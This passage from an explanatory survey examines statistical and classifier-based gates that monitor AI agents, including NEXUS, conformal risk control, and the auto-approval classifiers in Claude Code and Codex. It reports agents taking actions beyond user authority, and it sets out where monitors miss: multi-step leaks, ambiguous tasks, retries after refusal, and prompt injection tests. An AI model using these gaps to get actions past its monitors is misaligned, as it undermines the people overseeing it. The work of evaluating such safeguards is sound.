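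This requirement is hard to meet. In the paper's most realistic test, n was about 321 and the target was 8%. With δ = 0.05 and only four candidate thresholds, the required gap is 8.3 percentage points, which is more than the target itself.

The measured risk was still within the target. After the task became harder, ToolChain-CRC accepted failed runs in 5.5% of all tasks, compared with 35.5% for a gate that considered only the final answer. But it intervened in 86.4% of tasks and accepted the other 13.6%, so about 40% of the runs it accepted were failures. The conditions were extreme, since the agent retrieved the wrong material in 91% of these tasks. The agent used text search and fixed tools instead of a commercial language model, so the result is only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

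### Rules with tuned thresholds

*NEXUS* (Hossain, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) relies mainly on rules. Its monitor checks an agent's plan, including the arguments and permissions of each step, before any tool runs. Nine rules test for problems such as irreversible actions or missing permissions, and a separate check scans for passwords and sensitive files. A small statistical model also estimates the plan's risk from nine features.

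The monitor blocks the plan if it finds two critical violations. If it finds only one critical violation, it blocks the plan when the estimated risk is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user. Less serious violations lead to a question or a request for revision. If no rule fires, the monitor still asks the user when the estimated risk is at least 0.70.

Hossain and colleagues chose these two thresholds on 63 validation cases and attach no risk guarantee to them. That is too few cases to support a strict guarantee. Even if a threshold fixed in advance produced no errors on all 63, this would show with 95% confidence only that the risk was below about 4.6%. In their tests, changing the thresholds did not affect which unsafe plans the monitor caught, only how it responded to them.

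The monitor's accuracy depended on whether the danger was visible in the plan. The table uses the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe plans caught with the share of warnings that were correct. A perfect monitor has an F1 score of 1.

| Test | F1 |
|---|---|
| Plans generated from the developers' own templates | 0.949 |
| R-Judge, records of other agents' behaviour | 0.861 |
| AgentHarm, pairs of harmful and harmless requests | 0.591 |

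AgentHarm often pairs a harmful request with a harmless one that uses the same tools, and NEXUS's input did not include the wording of the request. NEXUS scored lower than 0.667, the score for flagging every case. On 200 harder cases that did not follow the wording of the rules, NEXUS allowed 23 of the 165 plans that needed intervention and stopped 16 of the 35 that needed none.

Harm can also be spread over several steps. Reading a confidential file and sending a message may each be fine, but together they can leak information. A version of NEXUS that judged each turn separately caught none of 95 such cases. A version that kept a record of what the agent had already seen and been allowed to do caught all 95 and stopped none of 25 harmless sessions. Hossain and colleagues wrote these sessions themselves, so real ones may be harder.

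### Calibrating on complete attempts

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, November 2026) shows how to calibrate a gate that changes the course of a robot's task. The models turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A predictor estimates how far the proposed movement is from what an expert would do. If the estimate is above a threshold, the expert acts instead.

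Learn then Test is applied to whole task attempts. For each candidate threshold, the attempts are run with the gate in place and the failures are counted. Of the thresholds that pass the test, the one that triggers requests to the expert least often is chosen.

The guarantee therefore covers the failure rate of whole attempts. It doesn't require the steps to be exchangeable or a stricter threshold to be safer, because each attempt already includes all the effects of the gate's decisions.

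The robot also stores the expert's corrections and uses them later, which changes its behaviour. The guarantee still holds if the designer recalibrates on fresh attempts after every update and divides δ among the rounds.

The experiments used three models on four groups of simulated tasks, with another trained policy as the expert. The table gives averages over the four groups.

| Model | Success without help | Success with the gate | Steps handed to the expert |
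|---|---|---|---|
| MiniVLA | 51.8% | 62.8% | 20.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 62.8% | 72.0% | 49.0% |
| OpenVLA | 57.4% | 68.6% | 33.3% |

The gate met its success target in 11 of 12 combinations and missed the other by 1.1 points. The timing of requests mattered, since π₀-FAST reached only 65.5% when requests were equally frequent but made at random. However, the targets were modest, ranging from 35% to 80% success.

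This approach needs an environment that the designer can reset and rerun for every threshold, such as a simulator or a copy of a database. Real bank transfers can't be rerun this way. The approach would also have to count harmful outcomes separately from failed attempts, because a failure may only mean that the robot put a bowl in the wrong place.

### When no gate can meet the target

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, examines when calibration can succeed. The system studied answers questions, classifies text and extracts information from it, and may withhold an answer. The target α limits the average error among the answers it gives.

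Let μ be the average error if the system answers everything, and p the share of cases it answers. An impossibility result follows in three steps:

1. The given answers contribute at most α · p to the average error.
2. The withheld answers contribute at most 1 − p, because no answer can have an error above 1.
3. Therefore μ ≤ α · p + (1 − p), and the share withheld must be at least (μ − α) / (1 − α).

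More calibration data or a better statistical bound cannot lower this minimum. The table applies it to a 10% target.

| Task | Error without a gate | Minimum share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names in news text, large model | 24% | 15.6% |
| The same task, small model | 42% | 35.6% |
| Open-ended factual questions, average of five models | 80% | 78.2% |
| Extracting data fields, average of five models | 3% | None |

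A system reaches the minimum only if its score puts every completely wrong answer below every better one. Real scores don't separate answers this cleanly. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. At targets below 20%, the method could certify a threshold in only 51 to 80 of them, depending on the statistical bound. When Kotte calibrated a threshold on one dataset and tested it on another, the error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases.

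This minimum matters less when a smaller share of the agent's proposed actions is harmful, but the gate is then harder to test. Ordinary use supplies too few harmful tasks, so developers write or generate more, and the calibration data then no longer match ordinary use. CORA's hand-written tasks, for instance, came from a different source than its calibration data, so the guarantee did not cover them.

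Labels are another weak point. Feng and colleagues used a language model to decide whether a step was harmful, and instructed it to answer "no" in two of the three categories of harm if the evidence was insufficient. Such a judge will tend to undercount harm, and the error would carry over to a budget calibrated with its labels.

### Permission gates in everyday use

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a gate that replaces these requests. Read-only tools and edits within the project run without a check, and a language-model classifier reviews everything else.

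The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to get a command approved. A quick first check errs towards blocking, and a slower second check reviews whatever the first one flagged.

| Test set | Error | First check | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real commands from employees | False alarms | 8.5% | 0.4% |
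| 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 generated attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check removes most false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on 9 misses out of 52, which is compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified it as something the user had agreed to.

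After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach. A person takes over after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. Allowing retries makes false alarms tolerable, but it also gives a misguided agent several attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of passing, at least one of three would pass 43% of the time. The attempts are probably not independent, since the same classifier would judge similar commands.

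Asking a person for approval is a weaker fallback than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one dangerous command among their ordinary permission requests. Only 13.6% of testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, but ordinary users also approve 97% of requests. Anthropic made the classifier the default for most individual and team plans in August.

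The same article reports a browsing test in which Trajectory Labs, hired by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against any of three Claude models behind the gate. Repetitions of the same attack are not independent tests, so if we count only the 72 different attacks, the result is compatible with a success rate of up to about 4%. Without the gate, the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the test shows little about what the gate adds.

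An outside test produced much worse figures. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that researchers gave the agent deliberately ambiguous tasks and examined 253 actions. The gate missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the rest. The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the classifier, which still missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it did review. A miss rate therefore depends on the tests as well as the gate, and 17% is not an upper limit for other kinds of work.

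OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a similar gate for its coding agent, Codex. A second agent reviews requests to go beyond the sandbox, the restricted area in which Codex normally works. OpenAI reports that the reviewer approves around 99% of these requests and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval. Some refusals are correct, so the approval rate does not give the false-alarm rate. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Vaughan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's catch rates as 90.3% for actions that exceed the user's wishes and 99.3% for prompt injections. OpenAI measured safety on partly synthetic data because its own traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

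Neither company formally guarantees these rates. Anthropic says its gate "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. A guarantee on average risk would require labelled sessions that represent what customers do, and the developer would have to recalibrate whenever the agent or the classifier changed.
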